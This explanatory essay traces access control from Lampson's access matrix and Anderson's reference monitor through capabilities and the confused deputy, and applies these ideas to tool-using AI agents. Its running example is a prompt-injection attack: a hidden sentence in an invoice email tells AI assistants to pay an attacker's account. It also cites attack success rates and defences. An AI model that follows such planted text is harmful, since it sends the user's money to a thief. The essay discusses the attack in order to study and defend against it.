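# Reference monitors and capability tokens as access control for AI agents

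## How access control works and what an AI agent changes

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which programs may use which resources, and how. It developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, when many people began to share one machine and wanted to stop other people's programs from reading or damaging their files. Two ideas from that period recur in current work on AI agents. A *reference monitor* is a mechanism that checks every access by every program against that program's permissions. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it.

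Engineers designed reference monitors and capability tokens for programs that somebody had written in advance. An AI agent, however, is a language model with access to, say, a mailbox and a bank account, and its next action depends on text it has just read, which a stranger may have written.

### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

According to Lampson's *Protection* (1971), protection mechanisms began as a way to keep one user's malice or mistakes from harming other users. Lampson added that the same reasoning applies between programs, and most of the field's vocabulary is about programs. A *subject* is the program or user that attempts an access. An *object* is the resource it tries to reach, such as a file, a device, or sometimes another program. A subject's *authority* is the set of operations the system lets it perform.

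The subject is a program acting on behalf of a person or organisation, called the *principal*. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the principal the unit of accountability. Logging in links the program to the principal. In an example from their section *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, a user named Doe gives a password, the system checks it against a table, and Doe is then accountable for whatever the new process does. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, describes the aim as limiting what a program can reach to what someone has authorised for the user it runs for.

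Lampson set out who may do what as a grid, the *access matrix*, with subjects down the side and objects along the top. Here is a small one for a business owner who uses an AI assistant:

| | Mailbox | Customer list | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read | read | read balance, pay |
| Bookkeeping program | – | read, write | read balance |
| Backup program | read | read | – |
| Anyone who sends an email | deliver a message | – | – |

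To decide on a request, the checking mechanism looks up one cell. Trent Jaeger's textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the query as a subject, an object and a set of operations, and the reply as a plain yes or no. If the assistant asks to pay from the bank account, the cell contains "pay" and the answer is yes. (Anderson wanted the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to test completely.)

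Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole matrix. They can store the entries with each resource, as an *access control list* of the subjects that may use it, or with each subject, as a list of capabilities.

The important row is the bottom one, which allows anybody in the world to put text into the owner's mailbox. The matrix gives them no other permissions, so their entry under the bank account is empty.

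An empty cell protects less than it seems to, though, and this was true long before language models. Jaeger's chapter gives the example of a process with permission to write to a file holding a public key. A malicious process may trick it into making a harmful change, or take it over through a flaw such as a buffer overflow and then use its permissions. The lookup still returns yes, because the process being checked has permission to write to that file. Security people call a program a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority.

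### One turn of an agent

An *agent* here is a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions it proposes. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Instead, it emits a *tool call*, a structured text request for the software to run a particular function with particular arguments.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, write one turn of this loop as follows. At step *t* the model *f* receives a context *h*, made up of the user's request and all the earlier calls and results. It produces a reply *r* and a set *C* of proposed calls, possibly empty. Some subset *E* of those calls actually runs. The results, *O*, go onto the end of the context, and the next turn starts:

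$$(r_t, C_t) \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad E_t \subseteq C_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \,\|\, (E_t, O_t)$$

The loop stops when the model returns no more calls. In an agent with no checks, the software runs every call the model proposes, so *E* (the calls run) equals *C* (the calls proposed). Much of access control for agents concerns what happens between the model proposing a call and the software running it.

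The software that runs an agent's tool calls uses a stored *credential*, typically a token that the user granted when connecting the agent to a mail service or a bank. It attaches this token to each request, and the service checks the token and acts. The agent therefore works with its user's authority, as Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) observe in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, and a wrong value in an argument can make a call harmful even when the tool is the right one.

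An agent's context holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the text of every email or web page that a tool has returned. In AgentDojo, a test environment for agents built by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the software puts the documentation of all available tools into the prompt and converts each tool's result into formatted text for the model to read. The model receives all of this as one stream, and Debenedetti and colleagues note in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell the instructions in that stream from the data.

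Lampson explained protection using an idealised system in which processes communicate only by messages, and the system itself puts the sender's number at the front of each one. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender cannot alter the first number, so the receiver can base its decisions on who sent the message. An agent's software can also label an email before the model reads it, and developers train models to give such labels weight. But the label reaches the model as more text, and nothing guarantees that the model's output will follow it.

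This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which the model follows text in the data an agent reads as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the textbook example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve them for interview. Li and colleagues make an important distinction between injections that change which tools the model calls and those that change only the arguments.

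David C's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this attack entirely by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model has no separate channel for data and predicts the next token from all the text so far. His forecast is well informed, but nobody has proved it.

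Li and colleagues found that, with no defence in place, planted instructions in AgentDojo succeeded 21.2% of the time against Qwen3-max and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over six ways of wording the attack. Most attempts failed, and newer models may well do better than these two. That is only mildly reassuring, because a lookup in an access matrix that gave the wrong answer one time in six would not count as access control, and an attacker who fails can send another email.

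### The Harlow Printing invoice

Suppose the business owner tells her assistant to pay the invoice that Harlow Printing emailed her. She doesn't give an account number. People rarely do, because they ask an assistant partly to avoid looking it up.

The assistant has two mailbox tools, `search_mail` and `read_mail`, and a payment tool, `make_payment`, which takes an account, an amount and a reference. When the owner set up the assistant, she logged in to her bank, which issued a token that lets whoever presents it make payments from her account. The assistant's software stores the token and attaches it to every payment, so the model never handles it.

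Harlow's email asks for 480 euros and gives Harlow's account, which ends in 4417. Further down, in pale type that the owner would never notice, an attacker has planted a sentence telling AI assistants that Harlow has changed banks and that this invoice must be paid to the account ending in 9082, which is actually the attacker's. The attacker may have broken into Harlow's mail system, for example, or tampered with Harlow's invoice template. Nobody has touched the owner's laptop, her password or her bank.

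On the first turn the model proposes a search for Harlow's invoice. The software runs it with the mailbox credential and returns a list of messages. On the second turn the model asks to read the right message, and the full text of the email, planted sentence included, joins the context. On the third turn the model proposes a payment. It will be one of these two:

```
make_payment(account="...4417", amount=480, reference="Harlow invoice")
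make_payment(account="...9082", amount=480, reference="Harlow invoice")
```

The bank receives the same valid token whether the assistant pays the supplier or a thief. The access matrix allows both payments because the assistant may pay from the bank account, and the amount is correct in both cases. The payments differ only in four digits of the recipient's account number, and both account numbers came from the same email.

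This is a realistic case. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals in that set is to send as much money as possible to his own account. Li and colleagues describe a case much like the invoice, in which the user authorises a payment of 100 dollars to the company BillPay and injected text contains an instruction to pay 100 dollars to someone called Mallory. They call this a *within-tool* attack.

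The obvious first defence is to limit the agent to a list of permitted tools. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a version in which the model, GPT-4o, chooses the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted data, and can then use only those. Attack success fell to 7.5%. The defence works because many of the tasks, such as summarising emails, only require tools that read data. The attacker needs a tool that sends or changes something, so the attack fails if the model hasn't selected one.

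A tool allowlist can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the task requires. To pay an invoice, for example, the assistant needs `make_payment`, and so does the attacker. A check on tool names can't distinguish the legitimate payment from the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools required for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. Ameur and colleagues tested only attacks of this kind, 200 in total, each of which corrupts an argument of a tool call. All 200 ran with no defence, with a tool allowlist, and with a somewhat stricter check that the tool matched the action the user requested. This result is close to true by construction, because they designed the attacks to leave the tool unchanged, and it doesn't show how common such attacks are outside the laboratory.

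A finer matrix would stop the theft only if its entries were filled in correctly. Lampson left the choice of objects open, so a designer can treat every payee's account as an object with its own column. The assistant would then have "pay" under Harlow's account and a blank under the attacker's, and the lookup would block a payment to the attacker. But someone has to write that entry for this invoice, and has to know which of the two numbers in the email is Harlow's. The owner's request gives neither number. If the model writes the entry after reading the email, the planted sentence can influence the entry just as it could have influenced the payment.

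This can also go wrong without an attacker. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a summary to her manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The recipient is wrong even though the directory is trustworthy. The owner's assistant could make the same kind of mistake by relying on an old, genuine email that lists an account Harlow closed two years ago.

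Several parties could decide whether to allow a payment, but each has different information. The model has both the owner's request and the email, but the email can influence what it does. The attacker can't reach the bank in this example, but the bank receives only a token, an account number and an amount, so it can't check the payment against the owner's request. The owner knows what she wants and could approve each payment by hand. However, Li and colleagues point out that users accept the vast majority of such prompts, and she would have to notice four digits to catch a fraudulent payment.

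David C would put the safeguard in ordinary deterministic software outside the model. He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If this rule were applied strictly here, the assistant would lose `make_payment` as soon as it opened Harlow's email. The attack would fail, but Harlow would not get its 480 euros. A usable system has to allow the payment to Harlow and block the attacker's call. Which component should decide whether a proposed action runs, and on what information?

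## 1972: Anderson's reference monitor and its three requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but no computer on the market could reliably keep those users apart. The study it commissioned from Anderson drew on a panel of specialists from universities, industry and the National Security Agency. The panel concluded that one small mechanism should check every access a program makes, using permissions that someone outside the program had already set.

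### The Air Force's problem

Most military computers at the time were *closed*, meaning everyone who used the machine was cleared for the most secret data on it. This removed the insider threat by definition, as Anderson put it, but it was expensive. Commands bought separate computers for separate jobs, ran classified work at night, when they could disconnect the terminals, and cleared staff who had no need to see anything secret. The panel estimated the cost at about $100 million a year.

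*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes the *open* system the Air Force wanted instead. Some users would lack clearance for the most secret data on the machine, or have no clearance at all, and users would write and run their own programs. Two of the commands the panel consulted thought that less than one percent of their data was secret, yet the need to protect it determined how they ran everything else.

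The panel assumed that one of these users was malicious. Anderson admitted that people often called this assumption paranoid, but fear of a malicious user was the real reason security officers refused to mix secret and ordinary work on one machine. They worried less about accidents. Security staff said informally that shared computers leaked secrets by accident less often than people handling paper did. The term "malicious user" let the panel skip arguments about motive, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk can write the same program.

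Guards and encrypted telephone lines don't stop such a user, because he is already logged in with a valid account. The defence has to be in whatever controls the programs he runs. A stranger who emails an AI assistant has no account, but may be able to influence a program that has one.

The panel had good evidence that existing machines would not stop a malicious user. Every known attempt by a "tiger team", a group that tests a system by trying to break into it, had succeeded. Anderson estimated that someone who knew the target could find and exploit a flaw in almost any current system within a month, for less than $3,000. After one break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it. The repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years, and the next team got in with less than a week's work.

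He also thought these exercises were poor evidence of safety. A team that gets in has found one flaw, but the system's security remains unknown if the team fails. The same caution applies to the success rates researchers report for attacks on AI agents, which cover only the attacks somebody tried.

### The concept and the mechanism

Anderson distinguished the *reference monitor*, the idea of checking every access, from the *reference validation mechanism*, or monitor for short, which is the hardware and software that do the checking on a particular machine. The distinction is useful because only the mechanism can have bugs.

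Saltzer and Schroeder explain a simple mechanism of this kind. A hardware register holds two numbers, a base and a bound, which mark out the stretch of memory a program may use. If the stretch starts at address 4,000 and is 1,000 locations long, the hardware lets the program read address 4,200 but not 7,000. A program that could load its own numbers into the register could give itself the whole memory. To prevent this, the register accepts new numbers only when an extra bit in the processor is on. That bit is on only while the *supervisor*, the part of the operating system that manages all the other programs, is running.

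Anderson's panel set three requirements for any such mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

Anderson considered the reason for the first requirement obvious. If a malicious user can alter the monitor, nobody can rely on its decisions. The extra bit in the processor helps meet this requirement by preventing users' programs from accessing the register.

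The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor later became known as *complete mediation*. It applies to the operating system too. Anderson wanted the supervisor to have only the user's permissions when it opens a file for that user.

Some programs can't work under that restriction. A program that checks passwords, for example, has to read a file that ordinary users may not read. Under Anderson's rule, any program that the system exempts from checking becomes part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test completely. All the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold are now called its *trusted computing base*.

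This rule is useful for thinking about agents. Suppose the business owner's assistant has a monitor that compares every payee with an approved list, but the model may add a payee when an email gives a good reason. The model is then part of the security apparatus. It fails the requirement to be tamperproof because an email can change what it does, and it fails the requirement to be testable because nobody knows how to test a language model completely.

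Anderson worded the size requirement most carefully. The mechanism had to be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". The security of the whole system depends on this mechanism, so the system can't be certified unless someone establishes that the mechanism works correctly in every case. In the second volume he went further and equated the requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct. In 1972 nobody had published such a proof for a program of more than a few hundred lines, and he thought that even a minimal security system would be at least ten to a hundred times longer. Nobody knew how to verify what the panel was specifying, so it asked for research money to find out how.

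### GCOS III

Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The 635 had a bounds register much like the one described above, which kept a user's program inside its own memory. To read a file or print a line, the program had to ask GCOS, which was in effect an extension of the user while it worked on the request. Most of GCOS ran in supervisor state, in which the hardware suspended bounds checking. GCOS could therefore do work for a user that no monitor checked.

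Anderson considered GCOS too large for its whole supervisor to count as the reference monitor, even if the supervisor did its own checking and never stopped running. With its supporting software, GCOS III came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse and test completely. Several successful penetration exercises had also shown that it wasn't tamper-proof. He added that a similar criticism applied to every other system on the market.

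Anderson explained why engineers left supervisors unchecked. A supervisor needs to reach all of memory to do its job, and most machines offered no convenient way to limit a particular service to the memory of the user who had requested it. Often the service had no way to identify its caller. One supervisor accepted any value stored in its own area of memory, on the assumption that the system must have put it there, without checking who had supplied it. Penetrators used one request to get their own value stored in that area and a second to make the supervisor act on it.

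An appendix describes an attack on GCOS III. The operators knew that the system was vulnerable, so they had taken assembly language away from users at terminals and left them only BASIC and a cut-down FORTRAN. The penetrators found a way to make a FORTRAN program jump into its own data, so that numbers entered as data ran as instructions. They then had the program ask GCOS to look up a name that did not exist. GCOS copied part of its list of users and passwords into the program's memory, found no match, reported an error and left the passwords there. The program then read them. The bounds register did not prevent this, because the program was reading its own memory.

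Anderson wanted to make such a language safe by rigorously separating code from data and checking that every jump landed in code. If David C is right that a language model has no separate channel for data, an agent's designer can't enforce the same separation inside the model.

### The security kernel

The panel thought patching systems like GCOS was futile. It proposed instead to gather everything that security depended on into one small part of the operating system, the *security kernel*. According to Anderson, this would contain the monitor, the controls on who could log in, and the records of what each user was allowed to do. The rest of the operating system could then have bugs without exposing secret data, because the monitor would check references made by that code as it would a user's.

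The plan needed suitable hardware because checking every memory reference in software would have been too slow for general programming. The panel favoured machines with *descriptors*, entries that each point to an object and state whether a program may read, write or execute it. The system gives each running program a table of descriptors, which the processor checks on every reference. An operating-system service working for a user gets that user's table, so it can reach only what the user can. Descriptors alone didn't make a machine secure. The Burroughs 6700 left some where users' programs could access them, which made it very difficult to be sure that nobody had changed them.

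A protected entry that both points to an object and states its permitted use is close to a capability. The two ideas share a source, since Anderson credited the reference monitor and its requirements to Lampson, to Graham and Denning, and to others who had been developing capability models.

The panel was more optimistic about systems whose users didn't write programs, such as the many Air Force systems where people only queried a database. Anderson thought that a monitor written in ordinary software could work there, provided that the query language was weak enough. Users should refer to data by name and never by its location in storage, have only the functions that the application needed, and have no way to reach a general programming language. The owner's assistant, with two mailbox tools and a payment tool, is in roughly this position. An agent that can run any command on a computer is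 much closer to the malicious programmer. Even in a query system, somebody might have planted a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls, in the operating system underneath.

### What the concept takes for granted

According to Anderson, a reference monitor is effective only if every user is positively identified at all times, the computer and its terminals are physically protected, the communication lines are secure, and the hardware works. He expected existing technology to meet most of these conditions and thought that hardware faults rarely affected security.

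The second volume shows that this was too optimistic about identification once computers were connected to each other. Suppose a user logs in to one computer, which then requests data from a second computer on her behalf. The second computer has to determine whether the request came from the first, whether the first has identified the user correctly, and whether both the user and the first computer may have the data. Anderson called this an unsolved problem. The owner's bank has much the same problem when the assistant's software presents her token.

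The monitor also needs a record of what each user may do. Anderson wrote that an "external authority" sets these permissions, and the Air Force had one. Before any program ran, officials decided who held which clearance and how secret each document was, and nothing a program read could change those decisions. In the Harlow invoice example, no such authority sets the permissions.

One attack in the second volume works even when permissions are correct. Daniel Edwards, a panel member from the National Security Agency, identified what Anderson called the *Trojan horse*. An attacker offers people a useful program, such as a text editor, which secretly copies their files while they edit them. Anderson blamed lax control over which programs people installed. A reference monitor would stop the editor from opening files that its user wasn't allowed to open, but the editor could still open all the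 others because it would run with the user's authority. An assistant that follows the planted sentence in Harlow's email does the same kind of damage, although nobody has tampered with its code.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a stronger goal, *confinement*, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring it can't release the data to anyone else. They thought complete confinement on a shared system was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

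### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles for protection mechanisms. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer published in 1974, based on his work on Multics, an early time-sharing system.

| Principle | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple |
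| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object |
| Open design | Assume that attackers know how the mechanism works |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only what the job needs |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on |
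| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy enough that people use it correctly by habit |

They offered these as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one, someone should review it and either deal with the problem or establish that it doesn't matter.

Complete mediation is essentially Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, but Saltzer and Schroeder worked out more of its consequences. Checks must continue during startup, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is difficult with an agent, because the assistant can make a call that contains an account number supplied by an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the user's authority may have changed. An "always allow"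 button on an agent's payment tool carries the same risk.

Saltzer and Schroeder's case for economy of mechanism supports Anderson's size requirement. A mistake that allows forbidden access won't show up in normal use, because normal users don't attempt it. Someone has to find it by reading the program line by line, which is practical only if the program is short.

A similar argument supports fail-safe defaults, the principle of denying access unless a rule grants it, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. If a rule meant to grant access contains a mistake, the system usually turns away a legitimate user, who complains. A mistake in a rule meant to deny access tends to let someone in, perhaps without anyone noticing.

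Anderson's three requirements do not include least privilege. A monitor can meet all three while enforcing an access matrix that lets every program do everything. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted each program to have only the privileges it needed for its job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. This restriction also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. To pay the Harlow invoice, the assistant's software needs permission only to pay Harlow 480 euros once, but its token covers any payment to anybody.

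Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Anderson had considered the last two essential to a secure system.

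## 1966 to 2016: capabilities and the confused deputy

A monitor like Anderson's decides whether a program may use a resource. The program usually identifies the resource by a name, such as a file name or an account number, which could have come from anybody. In 1966 Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the term *capability* in a design for an operating system whose programs refer to resources through capabilities. For decades afterwards, researchers disagreed about whether capabilities really differ from access control lists, and about which attacks they prevent.

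### The capability list

The textbook chapter *Early Capability Architectures* describes Dennis and Van Horn's design. The supervisor keeps a *C-list*, or capability list, for each running program. Every entry contains an identifier for one object and the rights it grants, such as "read" or "read and write". The program refers to an entry only by its position in the list. If the program tries to write to entry 3, the supervisor looks up that entry, checks that it includes the right to write, and finds the object.

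A program can't forge a capability because the supervisor keeps its list of capabilities in memory that users' programs can't write to. Guessing numbers doesn't help, since the number 9 refers only to the ninth entry in the program's own list. To get a new entry, the program has to either ask the supervisor to create one or get one from a program that already has it. The Magic Number Machine, which a group at the University of Chicago began in 1967, built this separation into the hardware. It had one set of registers for data and another for capabilities, and it divided memory in the same way. Users' programs couldn't treat a capability segment as data, since that would have let them forge capabilities.

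A capability system therefore still needs a reference monitor. Some part of the system has to guard the lists and look up every entry, and a bug there is as serious as a bug in Anderson's security kernel.

Dennis and Van Horn also let one program start another inside a separate "sphere of protection". The new program starts with an empty list, and its creator copies in the capabilities it needs. The creator can reduce the rights when copying a capability, for example from "read and write" to "read", but can't pass on a right it doesn't have. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is called *attenuation*. Dennis and Van Horn wanted this partly for debugging, so that a faulty new program couldn't destroy its author's files.

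A program could also offer a service to others through a *protected procedure*. The caller passes one capability with its request, and the procedure runs with its own C-list plus that capability. The procedure can access the file it was passed but none of the caller's other files, and its own private files remain inaccessible to the caller.

The first implementations had mixed results. A system at MIT with five terminals served students until the mid-1970s. The Chicago group ran out of money before finishing its machine. Berkeley's CAL-TSS was meant to serve several hundred users, but the university stopped the project in 1971, when it was clear that the system would be too slow and do too little. *Early Capability Architectures* attributes these shortcomings to unsuitable hardware and serious design flaws, among other causes.

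### The compiler and the billing file

In the late 1970s Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost some of its billing records without anyone breaking its access rules. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, tells the story, which he calls "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. It happened like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it, and could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output.
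2. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so the compiler had to write to a file in SYSX called STAT. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory.
4. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
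5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and opened it. The debugging output replaced the bills.

The operating system correctly allowed the write, since the compiler had permission to write to BILL. The customer didn't, but the system didn't check that. The term *confused deputy* comes from this case.

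Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and some people were entitled to put files there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody added the licence in a different part of the system.

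He attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, with no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Authority that a program uses without selecting it for the particular request is now called *ambient authority*. Tymshare tried adding a system call for switching between the two, so that the compiler could open the debugging file with the customer's authority alone. This would have stopped the attack, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection.

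With capabilities, the compiler uses the capabilities it holds instead of file names. It starts with one for writing to STAT, and the customer passes it a second for writing to the debugging file. It uses the first to save statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer who wanted to destroy the bills would have to pass a capability for BILL, which he doesn't have, and typing the file's name would not give him access.

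Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so he was not neutral. He reported that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, but gave no figures. Readers can check his argument about the compiler for themselves, and it doesn't depend on the claim about size.

An assistant that pays an invoice is much like the compiler, since the account number comes from the email and the authority comes from the owner's token. If the owner instead gave the assistant a capability for paying Harlow, a different account number in the email would have no effect. But she would first have to know which account is Harlow's, as she would with a finer access matrix.

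### Four things people mean by a capability

An access matrix can be stored by resource or by subject, which makes capabilities look like just another way to store the same permissions. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro set out to refute this view, which they called the "Equivalence Myth". To show that people really believed it, they got the security researcher David Wagner to say on record that he once had.

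They objected that the matrix records only who may do what at one moment and leaves out the rules for changing the entries, which differ between the two kinds of system. The references also point in opposite directions. An access control list points from a file to its users, so a program must identify the file in some other way, normally by a name that carries no permission. A capability is stored with the program and points to the file, so it can both identify the file and grant permission to use it.

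Miller and colleagues called this property *no designation without authority*, meaning that a program can't refer to a resource without also having the right to use it. An access-list system can't have this property. A weaker property is *no ambient authority*, which requires a program to select the authority it is using for each access. Unix lacks this property too, because a program that opens a file gives only the file's name, and the system decides whether to allow it based on the user's account. Any system with the stronger property also has the weaker one, because every reference includes the authority to use the resource.

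They thought much of the confusion came from people using the word "capability" for different things, and compared four models:

| | Access lists | Capabilities as rows of the matrix | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does referring to a resource always bring the authority to use it? | no | not specified | no | yes |
| Must a program select the authority it uses? | no | no | yes | yes |
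| Can programs create new subjects as they run? | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
| Can a resource also be a subject? | not specified | not specified | no | yes |
| Must a program have access to another before passing authority to it? | not specified | not specified | no | yes |

In the keys model, a program holds something like a metal key, which it can copy and give to anybody, but it still has to name the door separately. This is safer than ambient authority, because Hardy's compiler could keep one key for statistics and another for debugging output. But a program that tries every key on its ring until the door opens can be confused as easily as a program with ambient authority.

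The fourth model takes its name from object-oriented programming, in which an *object* is data bundled with the code that works on it. In an *object-capability* system, a capability is a reference to an object. A program that holds the reference can send the object a message, and the message can carry other capabilities. An object can therefore be a resource for one program and also hold capabilities of its own.

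The row about new subjects matters for least privilege. Access lists have to name their subjects, so administrators prefer a stable set such as user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate subject. When subjects are user accounts, the text editor in Anderson's Trojan horse example gets all of its user's authority. A capability system can start the editor with only a capability for the letter its user has opened.

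They argued that object capabilities are the "true" model because nearly all the major capability systems worked that way. They also conceded that two common complaints, that capabilities can't be confined and can't be revoked, are correct for the keys model, so the choice of definition matters a great deal. They counted signed certificates as keys, and a bank's access token is closer to a key than to an object reference, so the choice also matters for current systems.

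### Can a program be stopped from passing a capability on?

The complaint about confinement came from people who knew capability systems well. *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, Karger's 1988 Cambridge dissertation, examined why conventional capability systems could not enforce confinement. Karger designed an architecture called SCAP to fix the problem while keeping capabilities. He also acknowledged that KeyKOS had achieved confinement.

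An attack that Boebert published in 1984 shows what worried the critics. Miller and colleagues reconstruct it with two programs, one cleared for secret data and one not, and two areas of memory, one secret and one ordinary. The security policy lets a program read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so that secrets never flow downwards. The system hands out capabilities that match these rules. The uncleared program has a capability to write to the ordinary area, and it stores a copy of that capability there. The cleared program is allowed to read the ordinary area, so it can pick up the capability and use it to write secret data where anyone can see it.

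The attack works only if a program can copy a capability wherever it can copy data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, as the Chicago machine's design did. Suppose a system has separate rights for moving data and moving capabilities, and never grants the right to move capabilities between levels. The secret program can still read the ordinary area's data, but the attack fails because it can't pick up a capability there. According to Miller and colleagues, a formal proof from 2000 shows that any capability system with these separate controls can enforce the policy.

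Boebert's argument still holds where a capability is just a string of bits, as in the Amoeba operating system. Such a string can go anywhere text can, including into an email.

Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues raised a more practical objection to capabilities in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (1997). They were dealing with *mobile code*, programs that a web browser downloads from strangers and runs. If two programs can exchange references to objects, they can share capabilities outside the system's control. Everyone who grants a capability must therefore trust the recipient to protect it, and a browser may download any number of such programs. They still concluded that the three ways they compared of protecting Java systems, including capabilities, were equally secure in theory.

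Miller and colleagues reply that two programs in an object-capability system can exchange references only if capabilities connect them, because messages travel only along capabilities. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice needs a capability for Carol and another for Bob. If no chain of capabilities connects Alice's group of programs to Bob, no program in the group can give him anything. A designer who distrusts Bob can confine Alice's authority by ensuring she never gets a capability that leads to him.

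This is a good answer in principle, but it requires a system in which the unwanted connections are absent. That was evidently hard to build in Java-like languages. In *Discretionary Capability Confinement*, Fong later added annotations to such a language so that it could provably confine capabilities, which he said earlier capability systems of that kind could not do.

The concern about trusting recipients doesn't go away entirely, either. Suppose Alice can't pass her capability to Bob but can exchange ordinary messages with him. He can ask her to read the file and tell him what it contains, or to write to it for him. If she agrees, he gets much of the benefit of the capability without holding it.

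### Taking access back

The other complaint was that once a program has a capability in its list, nobody can take it back, not even the person who created the resource. Deleting the resource ends everyone's access, which is usually more than anybody wants.

Object capabilities allow a neater solution. Suppose the business owner wants to let a bookkeeping program use her customer list until the end of the year. She creates two small objects, F and R. She gives the program a capability for F and keeps the one for R. F passes every message to R, which passes it to the customer list:

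```
While the program has access:

  bookkeeping program ---> F ---> R ---> customer list
                                  ^
  owner --------------------------+

After the owner tells R to stop:

  bookkeeping program ---> F ---> R      customer list
                                  ^
  owner --------------------------+
```

The bookkeeping program can use F as if it were the customer list. When the owner tells R to stop, R drops its reference to the list. The program still holds its capability for F, but neither it nor any program it shared F with can reach the list through F. The critics were right that nobody can revoke the capability itself, but the owner can revoke the access it gave.

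In 2003, Miller and colleagues traced the idea of forwarders to Redell's 1974 MIT thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, and noted that engineers had built it into CAP-III, a Cambridge system. Long chains of forwarders could slow a machine down, but Karger suggested that the hardware could store where each chain led, and KeyKOS used that technique.

The owner does have to set up the forwarder in advance, because she can't insert one after giving the program a direct capability for the customer list. Messages also need a common format, so that F and R can pass on any request without new code for each kind of resource.

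### What the 2016 theorems add

For a long time, people argued for capabilities with stories and diagrams. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk designed a very small programming language and proved theorems about it. In this language, each piece of code runs with the authority of a principal, and each memory location has an owner. Some principals rank above others, and code may write to a location only if its principal ranks at least as high as the owner.

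They gave the language two sets of rules for enforcing this policy. Under the access-control rules, the system checks each write when it happens. Under the capability rules, it checks earlier, whenever a piece of code computes or reads a capability for writing to a location, and stops the program unless that code is allowed to write there.

Both sets of rules prevent unauthorised writes, but the access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow and some that they forbid. For example, a program that may write to location A but not to location B might try to store a capability for B inside A. The access-control rules permit this because the program is writing only to A, but the capability rules stop it because the program must never hold a capability for B.

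This supports what Miller and colleagues had said about the Equivalence Myth, although the model is idealized. It captures only one property of object capabilities, no designation without authority, and leaves out most of what makes them distinctive. Checking every value a program computes would also add a lot of overhead. Rajani and colleagues present their rules as an ideal version of what some practical systems do at their boundaries, such as the Firefox browser, which filters the references that pass between websites.

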